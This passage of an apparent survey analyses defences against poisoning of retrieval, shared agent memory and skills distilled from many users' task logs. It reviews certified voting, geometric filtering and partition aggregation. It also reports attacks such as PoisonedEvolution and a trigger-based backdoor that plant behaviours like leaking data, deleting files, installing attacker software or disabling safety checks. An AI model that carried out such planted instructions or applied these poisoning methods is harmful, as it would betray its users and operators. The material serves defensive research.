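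*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests for agreement geometrically. It uses a separate encoder, the kind of model that computes embeddings. For each record, it compares the encoder's internal state when given the question alone with its state when given the question and the record. Records that support the same answer should shift the state in similar directions.

The method subtracts the average shift, which mostly reflects the shared topic. It then takes the geometric median of what remains, which a minority of poisoned records can't move far, and scores each record by how far its direction is from the median and from its nearest neighbours. The main model reads only the best-scoring records, at most five out of ten.

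Quan and colleagues prove that all five are honest if fewer than half the records are poisoned, the honest records are close together and the poisoned ones are far away. With one poisoned record among ten, the proof applies only if that record is more than 12.5 times as far from the average honest record as the two most different honest records are from each other. Records written by different people seem unlikely to meet this condition, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

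In experiments across three models, three sets of questions and three attacks, attacks with one poisoned record among ten succeeded 3% to 11% of the time with the defence, compared with 24% to 65% without it. With Mistral-7B, attacks with two poisoned records succeeded less than 14% of the time, but with about four or more, the model gave the attacker's answer more often than the right one. The filter can also discard useful records. Without any attack, it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the MS-MARCO questions from 86% to 72%.

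Attacks designed with knowledge of the method did only slightly better, rising from 8% to 11% in one case. But these attackers couldn't query the encoder, and Quan and colleagues leave open what would happen if they could. The default encoder is publicly available, so a real attacker who guessed which encoder the operator used could test attacks on it.

### Comparing many small samples

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares groups of records instead of single ones. It retrieves eight records, forms all 56 possible groups of three, and joins the three embeddings in each group into one long list. For each group, it measures the distance within which more than half of all the groups lie, and it chooses the group with the smallest such distance. The model receives a weighted average of that group's three embeddings in place of the original text.

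This method relies on most groups containing no poisoned records. If one of the eight records is poisoned, 35 of the 56 groups of three are clean, which is a majority. If two are poisoned, only 20 are clean and the guarantee no longer applies. The researchers report a poisoning rate of 20%, but 20% of eight is 1.6, which they rounded down to one record, or 12.5%. Retrieving more records raises the share of poisoned records that the method can tolerate, but that share never exceeds about 21% with groups of three, or about 13% with groups of five.

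The certificate also guarantees less than RobustRAG's, because it limits how far an attack can turn the final embedding but doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. With Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the average bound was 1.23 radians, or 70 degrees, and in the worst case across models and attacks it was 134 degrees. In the small pool of upload records at the start, the record about dashboard colours was unrelated to the query and at 90 degrees to it. A bound this large therefore allows a completely different answer. Tan and colleagues also have to assume that poisoned groups lie apart from clean ones in order to conclude that the chosen group is clean.

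The method nevertheless worked well in tests. On Natural Questions with Mistral-7B, it cut the success rate of an attack with one poisoned record from 46% to 1% and raised accuracy from 26% to 62%. In another experiment, four of 20 records were poisoned, so only 49% of the groups of three were clean and the guarantee didn't apply. The attack still succeeded at most 2% of the time.

### Defending the search

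In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) try to keep poisoned records from being retrieved. They object that RobustRAG needs many records that each answer the question alone, and a separate model call for each record.

RAGPart splits each record into fragments and embeds each fragment. Five fragments can form ten different groups of three, and averaging the embeddings in each group gives ten versions of the record's embedding. The system searches with each version and keeps the records that appear most often across the ten searches. If an attacker relies on a few carefully chosen words to rank highly, most of the averages should dilute the effect of those words.

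Suppose two of a record's five fragments are poisoned. Only three of the ten possible three-fragment combinations contain both, so the record loses the vote if averaging neutralises combinations with just one poisoned fragment. If three fragments are poisoned, seven combinations contain at least two and the guarantee fails. This tolerance is a share of the fragments within a record, so it doesn't translate into a share of users.

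RAGMask retrieves more records than it needs and hides a few words of each at a time. If hiding certain words sharply reduces a record's match with the query, RAGMask removes those words and ranks the records again. It has no guarantee comparable to RAGPart's. Both methods reduced the success of four kinds of attack on two sets of questions. RAGPart was slightly better at blocking poisoned records, and RAGMask at keeping useful ones.

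Neither can stop a false statement that is naturally relevant, such as Pathmanathan and colleagues' example of a document claiming that the capital of France is Berlin. This is a serious gap for shared memory, where an attacker can describe the right problem and give the wrong fix. *MemLineage* (2026) describes another gap, in which an agent summarises poisoned content in its own words and the resulting record looks just like an honest summary.

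### What the defences cost

The table compares the work for one query with ten retrieved records. PRA-RAG uses groups of three, and RAGPart five fragments per record.

| Defence | Poisoned records the guarantee allows | Calls to the main model | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG, keywords | Fewer than the useful honest ones, at most 4 | 11 | None |
| ReliabilityRAG | 2, in the limit of large k | 11 | 45 contradiction checks |
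| RAGSentinel | 4, if they are far from the honest ones | 1 | 11 encoder passes |
| PRA-RAG | 1, for a limit on drift | 1 | Comparing 120 groups |
| RAGPart | Depends on poisoned fragments | 1 | 10 searches |
| RAGMask | No guarantee | 1 | One encoder pass per hidden piece |

Eleven calls take less than eleven times as long as one, because each is short and they can mostly run in parallel. Xiang and colleagues measured delays 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as those of ordinary retrieval. In tests by Quan and colleagues on Natural Questions, RobustRAG took 3.15 seconds per question, RAGSentinel 0.99 and ordinary retrieval 0.49. On Tan and colleagues' hardware, PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds and RobustRAG took 27. But comparing all groups of three from 16 records took 68 seconds, which Tan and colleagues cut to 11 by sampling 200 groups.

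### Consensus checks on an agent's memory

The defences above come from question answering over documents. A-MemGuard, by Wei, Yang and colleagues, applies a similar idea to agents. As *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes it, the agent reasons separately from each retrieved memory and compares the results. It filters out memories whose reasoning departs from the consensus and stores the faulty reasoning as lessons. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard stops more than 95% of attacks and reduces throughput by about 15%.

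This kind of check has the same limits as majority voting. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard works against attacks that add few records but fails when an attacker adds enough consistent records to form the consensus. An honest contributor's memory then disagrees with the consensus, so the agent might store it as a lesson in what to avoid. This would make the attack harder to undo than a single wrong answer.

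A consensus check also has nothing to compare when the agent retrieves only one memory. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of memory poisoning, uses an adapted version of A-MemGuard that skips the check in that case. The check therefore protects rare topics least, although they are the easiest to poison.

### A vote with three voters

How much protection a breakdown point of one half gives depends on how many voters there are. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) studies panels of language models that grade other models' answers. It takes the geometric median of the judges' scores, whereas earlier panels averaged them. With 30% of scores corrupted, a three-judge panel with 38 billion parameters in total outperformed a single judge with 675 billion by a factor of 1.31.

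The median withstands bad judges only if they make up less than half the panel, so a panel of three can withstand one. Two bad judges can move the result anywhere. Adding a fourth judge doesn't help, because two is still half the panel. Withstanding two bad judges takes a panel of five. Even a single bad judge on a panel of three has some influence. If the two honest judges score an answer 6 and 8 out of 10, the third can make the median 6 by voting 0, or 8 by voting 10.

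Judges also tend to fail together. Acharya and colleagues measured correlations of 0.45 to 0.53 between judges' failures. With three judges that each fail 10% of the time, at least two would fail together in 2.8% of cases if their failures were independent, and in at least 5.5% if each pair's failures had a correlation of 0.5.

If only three of the ten retrieved records address the question, there are only three votes. RobustRAG's answers also all come from the same model, so a phrase that misleads it in one record may mislead it in another. The certificates already allow for this by counting every poisoned record as a lost vote, but further votes can be lost if the model misreads unpoisoned records.

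### Answers that a majority can't find

Some answers need two records. One record might read "The new upload client splits files into pieces," and another "Split files need a longer timeout." A model given only one of them can't recommend the longer timeout to someone who has just installed the client.

Tests by Quan and colleagues suggest that RobustRAG lowers accuracy a lot on questions that require more than one document. Without an attack, it lowered accuracy by 16 to 21 percentage points on HotpotQA, which was designed to contain such questions, compared with 6 to 11 on Natural Questions. It was also less secure on HotpotQA, where one poisoned record succeeded 19% to 40% of the time, compared with 6% to 18% on Natural Questions. This is probably because few honest records contained enough information to answer a question alone, so few correct answers competed with the poisoned one. Xiang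 and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones and defending each separately, but they didn't test this.

A majority of records can also be honest but wrong. Suppose eight records recommend a timeout of 30 seconds, and two from last week recommend 60 because a new version needs it. A model given all ten records may use the dates to choose 60. A vote would give 30, and a geometric filter may remove the two newer records as outliers. These methods can therefore block a correction as effectively as they block an attack. An operator can reduce this problem by deleting old records, but has to know which ones are out of date.

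Long answers are harder to combine than short ones. When Mistral-7B wrote short biographies, ordinary retrieval scored 78.4 out of 100, compared with 64.8 for RobustRAG's keyword method and 71.2 for its better token-by-token version. An agent's work is even harder to combine, because ten isolated runs could each take a different series of actions, and counting keywords across them wouldn't produce a working plan. These methods are best suited to single decisions within a task, such as which timeout to set or which package to install.

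### A share of ten records

All these guarantees apply only when the attacker supplied a minority of the k retrieved records, and they do nothing to ensure that. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that RobustRAG protects only the answering stage and suggest pairing it with a defence at the retrieval stage.

Suppose each account in the running example can write one record on a topic, and the attacker's records rank first. If the model follows any record it reads, the attacker needs one of the 10,000 accounts (0.01%). If the agent retrieves ten records and takes a perfect majority vote, the attacker needs five accounts (0.05%) to force a tie.

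If one account can write ten records on the topic, it can cast all five false votes alone. An operator could prevent this by putting all of an account's retrieved records in the same group, so that each account corrupts at most one group's answer. RobustRAG groups records by rank instead. Grouping by account would make the certificate cover a number of corrupted accounts rather than a number of corrupted records, although poisoned web pages could still corrupt the records of several honest users at once.

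Retrieving more records raises the tolerance, but slowly. To make the attacker need 100 accounts, or 1% of users, the agent would have to retrieve 200 records, including at least 100 honest ones that each answer the question alone. It would also have to run the model separately on each of the 200 records for every query.

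## Splitting the pool and voting, and the limit on any defence

RobustRAG holds a vote among records only after retrieval has chosen them, so an attacker who supplies most of the retrieved records still wins the vote. An operator can instead divide the data before the agent learns from it, so that each contribution reaches only a small part of the system, however relevant it looks.

### One vote for each part of the data

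In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) applied this idea to image classifiers. They used a hash function, a fixed formula that turns data into a number, to assign each training image to one of G groups, and trained a separate classifier on each group. All G classifiers vote on each new image, and the most common answer wins. An image's group depends only on that image and its label, so an attacker can't move honest images between groups by adding, deleting or reordering others.

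Adding or deleting one image changes one group, and therefore at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the leading answer to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. If the leading answer has v₁ votes and the runner-up has v₂, then c changes can't alter the result as long as

v₂ + c < v₁ − c, or equivalently c < (v₁ − v₂)/2

This number is a certificate for that image, and it cannot exceed about half the number of groups. Replacing an image counts as two changes, because the new version may go into a different group.

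An operator can check the winning answer's lead without a clean copy of the data, as with a live vote over retrieved records. That answer may still be wrong, because the certificate rules out only errors that the attackers caused.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on three standard image datasets. The last column shows how many training images an attacker can add or delete while the system still provably classifies at least half of the test images correctly.

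| Training images | Groups | One classifier's accuracy | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| 50,000 photographs | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| 50,000 photographs | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
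| 39,209 traffic signs | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

The best result for digits is 0.85% of the training set, and the best for photographs is 0.018%. A classifier can learn something useful from only 20 digits, and the vote then averages out most of its mistakes. It needs far more photographs, so the operator can split the training set into only a few groups.

### Giving each user one group

A shared memory should hash user accounts instead of records, so that everything one person contributes stays in one group. Levine and Feizi didn't propose this, but their proof still holds if "user" replaces "image".

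Suppose the operator splits the 10,000 users into 100 groups of about 100. Without an attack, 90 groups would answer a particular query correctly and 10 would give the same wrong answer. If c malicious users each corrupt a different group, the right answer still wins as long as 10 + c < 90 − c. The agent tolerates up to 39 malicious users, or 0.39% of the total.

If the operator hashed records instead of accounts, a malicious user with ten records could reach ten groups, and four such users could force a tie. Hashing accounts also removes the need for a cap on records, at least for this guarantee, because someone who writes 1,000 records still controls only one group. A hijacked account stays in its original group, so it counts as one change, not two.

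If the agent stores records, it searches each group's 1,000 records separately and answers once per group. If it learns skills, 100 evolvers each write their own version. Either way, each query takes about 100 runs of the model, and the answers must be short enough to compare. But ranking first in one group has no effect on the other 99, so an attacker who needed three accounts against plain retrieval with k = 5 now needs 40.

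The guarantee also covers attacks that work only when the query contains a chosen phrase. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this holds only if the phrase cannot produce the attacker's result without poisoned data.

The figure of 39 assumes that the attacker can choose each account's group, for example by trying names until one hashes to the group he wants. If the operator keeps the hash secret, some malicious accounts will land in the same group as each other or in one that was already wrong. The attacker would then need about 59 accounts on average to corrupt 40 of the 90 correct groups.

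Poison that arrives through honest users is a bigger problem. In the earlier example, an outsider's web page brought the number of accounts with poisoned records to 600. If those accounts were spread at random across the groups, nearly every group would contain poison, and the certificate would guarantee nothing.

### Choosing the number of groups

More groups mean more votes for the attacker to overturn, but each group has less experience to learn from. The best number of groups depends on how many users know about the problem. Suppose 100 of the honest users have dealt with stalled uploads. Groups with enough of these users answer correctly, and the other groups abstain. The table shows how many malicious users the vote would typically tolerate.

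| Groups | Users per group | If one informed user is enough | If a group needs three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 4 | 4 |
| 30 | 333 | 14 | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 31 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 47 | 0 |

If a group needs only one informed user to learn the answer, the tolerance rises towards 49, just under half of the informed users. If it needs three, most small groups never learn the answer, and about 30 groups works best. An agent faces both kinds of problem, so no single number of groups suits all its queries.

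Wang, Levine and Feizi (*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, 2022) get a slightly better certificate from the same data. Their method, Finite Aggregation, cuts the data into smaller parts and uses each part to train several classifiers. Each classifier still trains on as much data as before, but there are more classifiers. A poisoned example reaches several of them, but some may already have been wrong, and the attacker gains nothing from corrupting those.

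In the 90–10 example, this could raise the tolerance from 39 malicious users to at most 44, but the operator would have to run 1,000 agents instead of 100. A malicious user's part would go to, say, ten agents, of which nine were right and one was already wrong. Corrupting all ten would therefore shift the lead by 18 votes out of 1,000 instead of 20. On the photographs, using 32 times as many classifiers raised the share of test images certified against ten changes from 46.44% to 50.31%.

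### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

The same three researchers suspect that no defence can do much better than splitting and voting, so these small numbers may not be a weakness of that method in particular. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) proposed a limit that depends on how hard the task is to learn. Under this conjecture, if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to answer a query accurately, any defence working from N examples tolerates at most on the order of N/n poisoned ones. Each query has its own n, so the same pool can tolerate more poisoned examples for some queries than for others.

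The argument uses two possible worlds in which uploads from behind a certain firewall make up 0.1% of all records. A longer timeout fixes these uploads in world A but not in world B, and everything else is the same. A learner with 100 clean records has at most a 10% chance of having seen even one firewall upload, so it can usually only guess which world it is in. To be reliable in both worlds, it needs on the order of 1,000 records.

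Suppose the pool has 100,000 records and world A is the real one. An attacker can rewrite the roughly 100 firewall records so that the pool looks exactly as it would in world B. No defence can tell the two worlds apart from the records alone, so any defence that would answer correctly in world B answers wrongly in world A. The attacker has to change only about N/n records, where N = 100,000 and n = 1,000.

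Wang and colleagues prove both halves of this argument for any two distributions. They replace the 0.1% with the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same event. In their proof, the attacker knows the distribution of clean data and can delete examples as well as add them, and the budget is an average over possible pools.

If the conjecture is right, splitting and voting is close to the best possible defence. The N examples split into N/n groups of about n, each just large enough to learn from. When a clear majority of groups answer correctly, the vote tolerates malicious examples numbering up to a fixed fraction of the groups. The same reasoning applies to users. If the best learner needs 100 users' records, 10,000 users make 100 groups, and the 90–10 vote tolerates 39 attackers.

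A learner that needs less data makes a better defence, because the same pool can be split into more groups. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on randomly altered copies of the images, which let the classifiers learn as much from about half as many photographs, or from a quarter to a third as many traffic signs. With more and smaller groups, the vote could withstand twice as many poisoned photographs and more than three times as many poisoned traffic signs, at similar accuracy. In the running example, an agent that learned as much from 50 users as it previously did from 100 could use 200 groups, and a 180–20 vote would tolerate 79 malicious users.

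### Isolated facts and shared structure

Two of the cases where the conjecture holds are extremes, and an agent's memory contains something of both. In the first, the data consist of M facts, none of which can be inferred from the others. With 20,000 such facts in a pool of 100,000 records, each fact has about five records. A learner that samples records at random needs on the order of 20,000 samples to be likely to see any particular fact. An attacker can erase a fact by replacing its five records, so the tolerance is about 1/M of the pool, here 0.005%.

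In the second case, every item belongs to one of a few recognisable kinds, and each kind has its own answer. Suppose the 20,000 facts are cases of 50 kinds of fault, each with a different fix, and the learner can already tell which cases are of the same kind. It then needs only on the order of 50 records to match fixes to faults. To mislead it, the attacker in the proof swaps two fixes throughout the pool, which means changing 2/50 of the records, or 4,000 instead of five. But a successful attack changes the answers for 800 of the 20,000 cases instead of one.

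Levine and Feizi measured how much shared structure can help in a second version of their method, where the attacker can change the photographs' labels but not the photographs themselves. Every classifier can therefore safely learn the kinds of image from all 50,000 unlabelled photographs, and needs labels only to name them. With 1,000 groups of 50 labels each, a single classifier was right 75.83% of the time, compared with 23.20% for one trained only on its own 50 photographs. The vote was right 89.02% of the time, and half of the test images withstood 392 changed labels, compared with nine added or deleted photographs in the original method. Part of the improvement comes from assuming a weaker attacker, but learning more from each label made it possible to use so many groups.

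A language model has already learned a lot of structure from its original training. It can recognise that two differently worded reports describe the same upload problem, so a few records may be enough to teach it the fix. This probably makes general skills, such as diagnosing failed deployments, relatively hard to poison.

Better models can greatly raise the number of malicious contributors an agent can tolerate when learning general skills, but they help much less with isolated facts, such as a customer's delivery address or the name of an internal server. Even a model that learns a fact perfectly from a single record still has to see that record, because no other record implies the fact.

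### How far to trust the conjecture

Wang and colleagues present a third proved case, in which the examples of each class form a bell curve around an unknown centre. They show that the learner needs at least a certain number of clean examples and that a matching share of poisoned ones is enough to defeat any defence. But the proof doesn't supply a learner that succeeds with that few clean examples, which the conjecture also requires. When the query's distances to the two nearest centres differ by a small amount g, the proof's lower limit on clean examples grows like 1/g, whereas telling which centre is nearer takes on the order of 1/g² examples.

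Because of this gap, the conjecture seems to be false for some noisy questions. Suppose the operator wants to know whether a longer timeout fixes more than half of stalled uploads, and the true rate is 51%. The operator needs about 4,100 clean records to get this right 90% of the time, so with 100,000 records, N/n is about 24. A pool of that size would typically contain about 51,000 successes and 49,000 failures, so an attacker would have to rewrite about 1,000 records, or around 40 times N/n, to force a tie in a simple majority vote over the whole pool. With a true rate of 50.1% and a large enough pool, the attacker would have to rewrite around 400 times N/n, so no fixed constant would make the conjecture true.

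Splitting is also a bad defence for such questions, because it loses most of the advantage of having 100,000 records on one point. The conjecture is more plausible when individual records are reliable but each answers only a few questions, which fairly describes much of an agent's memory.

Later research has used the conjecture more as a guide than as a way to calculate safe limits. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note that n is usually unknown and that the constants hidden in "on the order of" can matter a great deal in practice. They also consider the conjecture too pessimistic about attackers who can only add data and want to lower overall accuracy.

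Finite Aggregation with 1,200 groups certifies none of the digits once 1% of the training images are poisoned. Yet with 3% poisoned, the best general attack that Suya and colleagues cite lowered an ordinary network's accuracy only from over 99% to about 90%. Some of this difference arises because the certificate understates how much poisoning the method can withstand. The rest may arise because a general attack must use the same poison against every test image, whereas the certificate allows for a different attack on each one.

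### Attackers who know the question

*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) credits the learning theorists Michael Kearns and Ming Li with showing in 1993 that the share of malicious examples is essentially a lower limit on the error any learner can guarantee. More exactly, if a share ε of the examples is malicious, the limit is ε/(1 − ε), or about 1.01% for ε = 1%.

Tolerating a malicious share close to the limit also takes a lot of data. In *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise*, Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues prove that the minimum number of examples needed grows rapidly as the malicious share approaches the maximum that the target error allows. For a target error of 2%, that maximum is 1.96%, and raising the malicious share from 1% to 1.9% makes one term of their bound 250 times larger.

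These results, including the 1% average error, assume that the attacker doesn't know which question comes next. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who sees the question before replacing a share ε of the data. If some rule under consideration fits the clean data perfectly, the lowest error that a learner can guarantee is of order dε. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the possible rules can answer in every combination of yes and no. For unrelated yes-or-no facts, d is the number of facts.

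The extra factor of d arises when the attacker can choose his target after learning the query. Suppose 20 rare topics each make up 1% of the records and 1% of the queries, and the rest concern one common topic. An attacker who controls 1% of the records can rewrite everything about one rare topic. He ruins 1% of queries if he has to choose the topic in advance, but if he knows the query first, he can target whichever rare topic it concerns, so 20% of queries are exposed. An attacker on a shared memory often has this advantage, because he chooses the queries he wants to control.

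More data helps if the number of poisoned records grows more slowly than the pool. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) proves that, under this condition, a task learnable from clean data is still learnable under targeted attack, with certificates. In one version, the learner trains only on a small random sample. If 100 of 100,000 records are poisoned, a sample of 32 has at most about a 3.2% chance of containing a poisoned record. If the pool grows tenfold and the number of poisoned records stays at 100, the learner can sample 100 records with at most about a 1% chance.

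Gao and colleagues show that if the poisoned share stays constant, the attacker can push the error towards 100% for some tasks. They also found in experiments that more accurate models, such as image-recognition networks, tended to be easier to attack this way. They suggest that models that memorise their data may be more vulnerable, which would be a problem for agents that store it outright.

An attacker can do even more damage when honest contributors disagree. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) shows that when no rule fits a task perfectly, the unavoidable extra error is of order √(dε). Ignoring constants, with d = 20 and 0.01% of the data poisoned (ε = 0.0001), this is about 4.5%, compared with 0.2% when a perfect rule exists.

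The learner also has to randomise its answers to do this well. Suppose 100,000 honest records are sampled on a question where opinion is evenly split. One side will usually lead by a few hundred, so an attacker who rewrites 316 records can reverse a strict majority vote about 95% of the time. The same attack has much less effect on a learner that shifts its probabilities gradually as the count changes. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that such a guarantee is possible even if the attacker can see the learner's random numbers in advance.

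### Why a median can still tolerate half

The median's breakdown point of one half is a share of the reports on a single question, whereas the tolerances here, mostly below 1%, are shares of a whole pool or of all users, so the figures are consistent. In the pool of 20,000 isolated facts, each fact has only five records. An attacker must corrupt three of the five to control their median, but those three are only 0.003% of the pool. In general, if M facts share a pool equally, half the records on one fact are about 1/(2M) of all records.

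The vote over groups also has a low tolerance because the certificate counts a group as lost as soon as it contains one malicious user. It does this because nobody knows how far one such user can sway a language model that learns from 100 people's records.

If each group instead took a majority vote among its 100 users, and every honest user knew the answer, attackers would need 50 accounts in each of 50 groups to force a tie. That is 2,500 accounts, or 25% of users, compared with 5,000 for a single majority vote over everyone. Splitting helps attackers who can choose their groups, because they can concentrate their accounts in half of them. An operator should therefore count everyone together when a question can be reduced to one number or one choice per user, and split the users only when the learning step is too complicated to analyse.

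## Distilling many users' task logs into shared skills

Writing a skill from many users' task logs is a learning step of this complicated kind. The attacker's main obstacle is the evolver, the model that writes the skill file. Once a poisoned sentence is in that file, it does not have to outrank other text each time someone asks a question, unlike a poisoned record in a case library.

### From logs to a skill

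SkillClaw, Alibaba's research system, compresses each session into a trace of the agent's steps, a summary and some scores. It then groups the sessions by the skills they used. If 30 sessions used the deployment skill, a component called the evolver reads all 30 alongside the skill's current file. Ma and colleagues compare this to a natural experiment, because the skill stays the same while the users and tasks vary. The evolver can refine the skill, create a new one, or skip the update if the evidence is weak. Sessions that used no skill form a separate group, which the evolver searches for procedures worth turning into skills.

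Each night, the system runs the old and new versions of a skill on tasks from that day, and a model compares the results. If the new version did better, every user's agent receives it the next morning. In a six-day trial with eight simulated users, scores rose in all four reported task categories, for example from about 23% to 35% in search and retrieval.

*Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses each log separately and then combines the lessons. Failed tasks go to an error analyst, a model that can inspect the agent's files, compare them with the right answer and test a fix. It discards any failure it can't explain. Successful tasks go to another analyst, which picks out behaviour worth repeating. Each analysis produces a proposed edit to the skill. The system merges these edits a few at a time, then merges the results, until one edit is left. In one run, it reduced 323 edits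 to one in four rounds.

### Recurrence as an aggregation rule

Both systems need to separate general lessons from accidents, and they do it largely by looking for repetition. SkillClaw instructs its evolver to edit a section of a skill if multiple sessions point to the same fault in it. Trace2Skill instructs the model that merges edits to treat similar edits from different logs as evidence of a "systematic" property of the task.

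Ni and colleagues justify this by arguing that the edits are independent, since each comes from a different log. That is reasonable in their experiments, where the operator's own agent produced every log, but much less so when one person can contribute several. SkillClaw's evolver cannot detect when several logs come from the same person, because the session files that Ma and colleagues describe identify the session and the task but not the user.

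In a simple model of such a rule, the evolver adopts a lesson once t of the n logs in a batch support it, so the breakdown point is t/n. If t stays at three while the batch grows from 30 logs to 3,000, the breakdown point falls from 10% to 0.1%, whereas a median's would stay at about 50%. A real evolver has no fixed t and also weighs how plausible and useful a lesson looks. Nobody has reduced this to a formula, so its breakdown point is unknown.

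Honest logs may also do little to counter a false lesson, just as few honest records contradict a planted instruction in retrieval. If the false lesson is to turn off a security check before uploading, most honest logs only record uploads that worked or failed for other reasons, so the evolver has no reason to treat them as evidence against it.

### Three malicious logs in thirty

In *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (August 2026), Chen, Jiang and colleagues measured how many logs an attacker needs. Their attacker can read the current skill and contribute logs, but can't see other users' logs or the evolver's instructions. The attack, PoisonedEvolution, was designed to add one of four behaviours to a skill for editing spreadsheets: leaking data, deleting source files, installing software from the attacker's server, or turning off safety checks. The payloads pointed to harmless test addresses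 and files, and the researchers never ran them. A trial counted as a success if the evolver added the target behaviour to the skill's text.

In the main experiment, each trial gave the evolver 27 honest logs and three malicious ones for a single round of updating. On SkillClaw, the behaviour ended up in the skill in 546 of 600 trials, or 91%. When four of the evolvers had to create a skill instead of refining one, they included the behaviour in 490 of 600 trials.

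The results depended on the choice of evolver. GPT-5.4 wrote the behaviour into the skill in 70 of 100 trials, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and the larger of two Qwen3.5 models did so in all 100. GPT-5.4's rate also varied widely by behaviour. It accepted the attacker's software server in 7 of 25 trials, but the instruction to turn off safety checks in 24 of 25. An operator who tested only the software server would have greatly overestimated the protection GPT-5.4 provides.

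On Trace2Skill, three malicious logs out of 30 planted the intended behaviour in 369 of 600 trials (61.5%). Turning off safety checks had been the easiest behaviour to plant on SkillClaw, at 97%, but was the hardest on Trace2Skill, at 19%. All the logs were of failed tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest that the error analyst, which looks for a missing step that explains a failure, rarely identified turning off a safety check as that step.

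Merging in small groups may also help. If the system randomly divides 30 edits into groups of five, the three malicious ones all land in different groups about 60% of the time. Their repetition then becomes visible only if at least two survive the first round of merging. This protection is limited because the merging instructions also tell the model to keep edits that are unique and useful.

### Counts and fractions

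The most informative experiments varied the number of malicious logs and the size of the batch separately:

| Malicious logs | Logs in the batch | Malicious share | Skills poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 3.3% | 5 of 25 |
| 2 | 30 | 6.7% | 21 of 25 |
| 3 | 30 | 10% | 25 of 25 |
| 3 | 10 | 30% | 25 of 25 |
| 3 | 100 | 3% | 22 of 25 |
| 1 | 100 | 1% | 0 of 5 |

With one to three malicious logs in batches of 10 to 100, the number of malicious logs predicts the attack's success much better than their share of the batch does. Studies of poisoned training data have found something similar. One malicious log in 30 succeeded 20% of the time, while three in 100, nearly the same share, succeeded 88% of the time. Adding a second malicious log to a batch of 30 raised success from 20% to 84%. With three malicious logs, cutting their share from 30% to 3% lowered success only from 100% to 88%, a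 difference of three trials in 25 that could easily be chance.

If control means success at least half the time, these results put the evolver's breakdown point at most at 2 in 30 for the smaller batch and 3 in 100 for the larger.

Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 logs in the running example used the deployment skill, and the evolver reads them all together. If three malicious logs were still enough, the attacker would need only 0.003% of the pool, which one account could supply. If he instead needed 3% of the logs on that skill, he would have to contribute 30, which would take three accounts at ten logs each, or 0.03% of users. Grouping by skill helps him in the second case because he needs 3% of 1,000 logs rather than 3% of 100,000.

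Nobody has tested a batch of 1,000, however, and the samples in the table are small. With 21 successes in 25 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 95%. The last row, with one malicious log in 100, has only five trials, all of which failed. If the true success rate were 20%, the rate observed for one in 30, all five would still fail about a third of the time. The result therefore doesn't establish that dilution stops a single malicious log.

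The trials that varied the batch size also used only one evolver, which Chen and colleagues describe as strong. A stricter evolver might require more repetition. The count alone doesn't guarantee success, since two weaker versions of the attack succeeded in only 8 and 11 of 25 trials.

### Checks that the experiment left out

Chen and colleagues turned off two optional parts of SkillClaw: a judge of session quality and a check on each new skill before publication. Neither depends on who contributed the logs, but the check might still have stopped many of the attacks. In the six-day trial by Ma and colleagues, this check, a nightly comparison, rejected the proposed updates in 13 of 19 cases. If it rejected poisoned updates at the same rate, the 91% would fall to about 29%, although the attacker could try again the next night.

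This estimate is rough because the comparison measures how well a skill works, not whether it is safe, so a malicious sentence could pass along with an improvement from honest users. Chen and colleagues found that one poisoned skill was still somewhat useful. An agent using it fully solved 20 of 100 spreadsheet tasks, compared with 18 for an agent with no skill. SkillClaw's test is harder to pass because it compares a new skill with its previous version instead of with no skill.

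The 91% figure also covers only the text of the skill. An agent that loads the file might refuse to follow the harmful instruction, or a restriction on its tools might block it. A skill can also remain dangerous for months before a task triggers the instruction.

### Poisoned skills in use

*Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (Luo, Wang and Shu, August 2026) did measure what agents do with a poisoned skill. The attacker could only send queries and read the replies, like an ordinary user. The planted behaviour depends on a trigger, such as a particular phrase in a later query. An attack succeeds if the agent completes a triggered task correctly and also carries out the attacker's action.

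In batches of 40 logs, the attack succeeded 39.4% of the time with five malicious logs and 51.7% with 20. Both rates are well below 91%, partly because the agent often failed the tasks, which limits how often any attack can succeed. Even writing the rule directly into the skill succeeded only 51.7% of the time, so five logs achieved about three quarters of what an attacker with full access to the file could. Raising the number to 20 added only 12 percentage points. The same 20-log design succeeded 45.6% of the time in the main experiment, so differences of a few points mean little.

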